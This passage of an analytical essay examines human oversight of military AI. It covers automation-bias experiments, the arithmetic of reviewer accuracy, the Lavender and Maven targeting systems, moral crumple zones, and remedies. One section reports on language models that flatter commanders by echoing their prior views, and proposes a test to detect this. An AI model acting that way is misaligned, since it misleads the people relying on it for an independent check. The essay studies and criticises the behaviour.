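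Annett and Giordano say that the shift in the human role has "measurable cognitive effects", but they report no measurements. They also say, without naming a system, that early reconnaissance systems have already narrowed the options people consider. Experiments offer better evidence on how much people defer.

### Following wrong advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.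 In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it, while experts know its limits. Switching is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, so these figures don't measure how often each group was misled. Harder pictures raised switching by three or four percentage points, while describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than two.

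Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey (2022) who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

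| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers in practice** | 52% | 77% |
| **Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all AI-advised rounds** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted)** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| **Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all AI-advised rounds** | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the best measure of automation bias, because it counts only rounds in which the AI could mislead someone and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and trust in AI. The cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. This result is encouraging for hybrid command. Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

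The gap between the public and the cadets may be weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The public scored 52% in practice on a task with two possible answers, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described as well tested, so part of the public's "bias" was sensible. The cadets could do the task and had less need of help. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets' result rests on only 20 mistakes.

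The last row needs even more caution. Kahn and colleagues read it as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. If about half the advice was right, as random assignment implies, then 44% of all rounds is almost nine in ten of the rounds with good advice. The cadets are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

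The experiment also left out Rostova's main reason for trusting ARGUS, a week of correct calls. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was right about half the time, and the participants apparently had no way to learn this during the scored rounds. So the cadets may have resisted this advice better than they would have resisted more accurate advice.

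Soldiers can defer to a machine because of policy as well as psychology. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. One cause was an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Teaching soldiers to doubt the machine would not have been enough if standard procedure was to rely on it.

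As an example of the opposite error, Kahn and colleagues say that the crew of the Vincennes rejected Aegis's correct identification of the Iranian airliner. This fits poorly with the official inquiry's finding that the crew misread the system's data under stress. Misreading a display is a different failure from distrusting it, and better training about AI would do little to prevent misreading.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

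To decide, a reviewer first needs time. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours without breaks have 288,000 seconds between them. If the machine produces 1,000 recommendations a day, they have 288 seconds for each, which may be enough to study an image, look at a map and ask a colleague. At 10,000 a day, they have about 29 seconds for each, although their formal authority is the same.

Even with enough time, review can lower accuracy. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time. Its reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, but also overturns 5% of its correct answers. The pair is then right in

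0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895

of cases, or 89.5%, slightly worse than the machine alone. The reviewer catches a large share of a small number of errors and spoils a small share of a large number of correct answers.

In general, if the machine is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *o* of its correct answers, review raises accuracy only if

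*c* / *o* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If the system is 90% accurate, the reviewer improves its results only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99% accuracy, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. A software update that makes the system more accurate can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a hindrance, even if her own work doesn't change.

But accuracy counts all errors equally, and in targeting some are worse than others. Suppose every recommendation is to strike. Without the reviewer, 10% of the strikes hit the wrong people. With her, 6% of the recommendations lead to wrongful strikes, and another 4.5% are valid targets that she lets go. She therefore reduces the expected harm if a wrongful strike is more than 1.125 times as bad as a missed target. Most commanders would surely think it was, except in a desperate defense. Human review may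 not improve accuracy, but there is still a good case for using it for strikes.

Research on civilian tasks gives similar results. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding the person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. If this pattern holds for planning, hybrid command will be harder to justify on accuracy as machines improve.

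These experiments used AI from before the current generation of models. In a more recent trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a language model designed for collaborative diagnosis. They scored about 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the model did, against 75% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the combined scores. The model clearly helped the clinicians, but the trial gives no sign that adding clinicians improved on the model alone. However, diagnoses have known answers, and patients don't try to deceive the model as an enemy would.

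### Commanders who hear their own opinion

The AI can also defer to the human, as PLA Daily describes in an article on models that flatter their users. The journalist Liu Zhen reports that the article blames this flattery on how the models are trained and on human feedback. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

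At a headquarters, the effect could build up over a single conversation. A general who expects an attack from the north asks the model to assess the northern threat, and it lists the reports that support him. He becomes more confident and takes the attack for granted in his next question. The article calls the result an "information cocoon" and says it can validate a choice the commander has already made. It also warns of worse misjudgements, losses and collateral damage.

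In this case the general does decide, in the sense that his opinion determines the outcome, but he loses the independent check that was the reason for consulting a machine. This makes automation bias harder to correct, because advice that helps against one failure can make the other worse. An officer who learns to challenge the machine will do better when it is confidently wrong, but a flattering model will change its answer to match the officer's opinion.

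An army could detect flattery fairly easily by giving a model the same reports twice, once with a commander who expects an attack from the north and once with a commander who expects it from the south. If the assessment changes with the commander, the model is repeating his view. PLA Daily's warning, as reported, includes no such test and no case in which flattery led to a bad military decision. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) argues more broadly that the Pentagon's rush to adopt language models threatens human judgement.

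### Lavender and Maven

A well-known dispute about human review in war concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. According to the investigation, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. One officer said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

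The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues take a position between these accounts. They say Israel used Lavender and another system, Gospel, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspects. In a footnote that relies on a December 2024 *Washington Post* report, they call the claim about seconds of review "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement.

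These accounts all agree that Lavender existed and that intelligence staff used it. The number of people marked, the error rate and the 20-second review time come from anonymous officers, and there seem to be no public records of how long reviews took. An officer could have spent 20 seconds on a target that colleagues checked for longer, so each side may be describing only part of the process.

The explanation about confidence levels is weaker evidence of human judgement than it first seems. If commanders accepted a system that was wrong about one person in ten, they made a real decision and should answer for it. But that decision was about a category, and it is possible that nobody judged whether a particular man belonged in it. If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. They were not necessarily attacked, and the dispute over how many seconds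 each review took is about whether review saved any of them.

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. It grew out of Project Maven, in which AI helped analysts find objects in drone footage. Zieliński (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, writes that the project reduced the analysts' workload and found more objects, but that people still had to interpret ambiguous findings.

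Kahn and colleagues report, citing Bloomberg's coverage from March, that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. These claims cover speed, but not how long a commander looked at each target, how many recommendations commanders rejected or how many were wrong. Without those figures, nobody outside the military can tell whether the commanders were deciding in more than a formal sense. The number of targets suggests that at least some of the time saved went into more strikes.

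Kahn and colleagues also say that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut targeting time by a factor of 100, with a staff of twenty. The corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 people. Those staff numbers also differ by a factor of about 100, so the saving may have been in people, not time. If so, each of the twenty was handling work that a hundred people once shared.

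### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

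One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators acted on what they saw and made mistakes that worsened the accident. Much of the blame fell on them, although someone else had designed the misleading instrument.

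A hybrid command could put an officer in the same position. Her name would be on the order, but people she has never met would have chosen the data, ranked the options and set the deadline. Annett and Giordano expect responsibility to spread across designers, commanders and operators until nobody can say whose decision it was. Elish's cases suggest that investigators, who need an answer, will then blame the person who pressed the button because that person is the easiest to find.

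This is a serious problem for designs that justify the human role by the need to hold someone accountable. If the officer had no real chance to detect the error, holding her accountable for it meets that need in name only. A court might well acquit her, since it would consider what she could have known, but she could still lose her career without a trial.

The decision logs that Annett and Giordano recommend could help or hurt her. A log that records only "approved, 14:02, Rostova" makes her look solely responsible. A fairer log would also record what was on her screen, how long she had to decide, what she asked for and which reports the system left out. Investigators could then trace the error to a designer, or to the general who demanded 10,000 recommendations a day.

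### Keeping the decision with a person

The simplest remedy is to have the commander form a view before she sees the machine's recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or request it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an army that chose software by user ratings would tend to reject those designs.

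Other results suggest that the benefit is limited. In the trial with clinicians, accuracy did not differ significantly depending on who went first. In the aircraft experiment, everyone answered before receiving advice, and people still switched to wrong answers. The experiment didn't test the reverse order, so it can't show how much answering first protected them. Someone who reviews hundreds of targets a day also doesn't have time for this method.

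Many proposals would require machines to explain their recommendations. Zieliński recommends explainable models along with training and several layers of oversight. But according to Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. PLA Daily makes the more promising suggestion that systems used for sensitive tasks should show their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusion, alternative scenarios and the level of risk. Contrary evidence gives an officer something to check for herself. If Rostova's screen had listed "consistent with a probe" beside the 98.7%, she would have had a reason to doubt the recommendation without having to think of one under pressure.

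Kahn and colleagues favor training as the remedy, and the cadets' results are compatible with it. But the Army had also selected the cadets, and they differed from the public in their skill at the task and in the year they took the test. The researchers say they can't prove that training made the difference. An academy could find out by giving the training to a random half of a class before the experiment and to the other half afterwards.

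Officers may also need to practise without the machine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This suggests that even experienced people's skills can weaken within months, though the study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. Writers who fear for the commander's *coup d'œil* have so far lacked this kind of measurement.

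A second model could also criticise the first. PLA Daily recommends that models check each other before people make the final decision. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If both rely on the false readiness reports that Lim describes, they will reach the same false conclusion, and their agreement may make the commander more confident than a single model would have. A second model from another developer, using sensor data instead of staff reports, would be a better critic. No public trial seems to have tested whether such a critic improves military decisions.

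An army could also choose its main system to suit the reviewer. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that armies should care less about a model's reliability by itself and more about its "cognitive fit" with the people who use it. The earlier calculation about review shows why this might work. Suppose a second machine is right only 88% of the time, but its mistakes are so obvious that the reviewer corrects 80% of them. If she still overturns 5% of its correct answers, the pair is right in 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.80 = 93.2% of cases, compared with 89.5% for the pair with the more accurate machine. A purchasing office that compared only the machines would therefore choose the less accurate pair.

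None of this helps a person who has no time to use it. Leins argues in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* that once a system is running, someone who merely watches it will almost certainly be unable to pause, question and stop it as Petrov did. Annett and Giordano observe that friction used to force commanders to pause and reflect, and that AI removes it. Their mandatory checkpoints would restore some of it. But they define meaningful involvement as the ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" the system's outputs. Because of the "and/or", an officer who could only allow an output would satisfy the definition.

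A limit on tempo would be stricter. An army might rule that no one may approve a strike on a building in less than five minutes, or that a reviewer may handle no more than 100 targets a day. The rule would need exceptions for incoming missiles, and an enemy without such limits might gain an advantage in a fast battle. It would be easy to enforce, because the software already records the time of each approval, but expensive to staff. Ten reviewers could spend 288 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations a day. To spend as long on each of 10,000, an army would need a hundred reviewers. Much of Maven's appeal is that twenty people can do the work of 2,000, and an army that wants people to judge each target will have to restore some of those positions.
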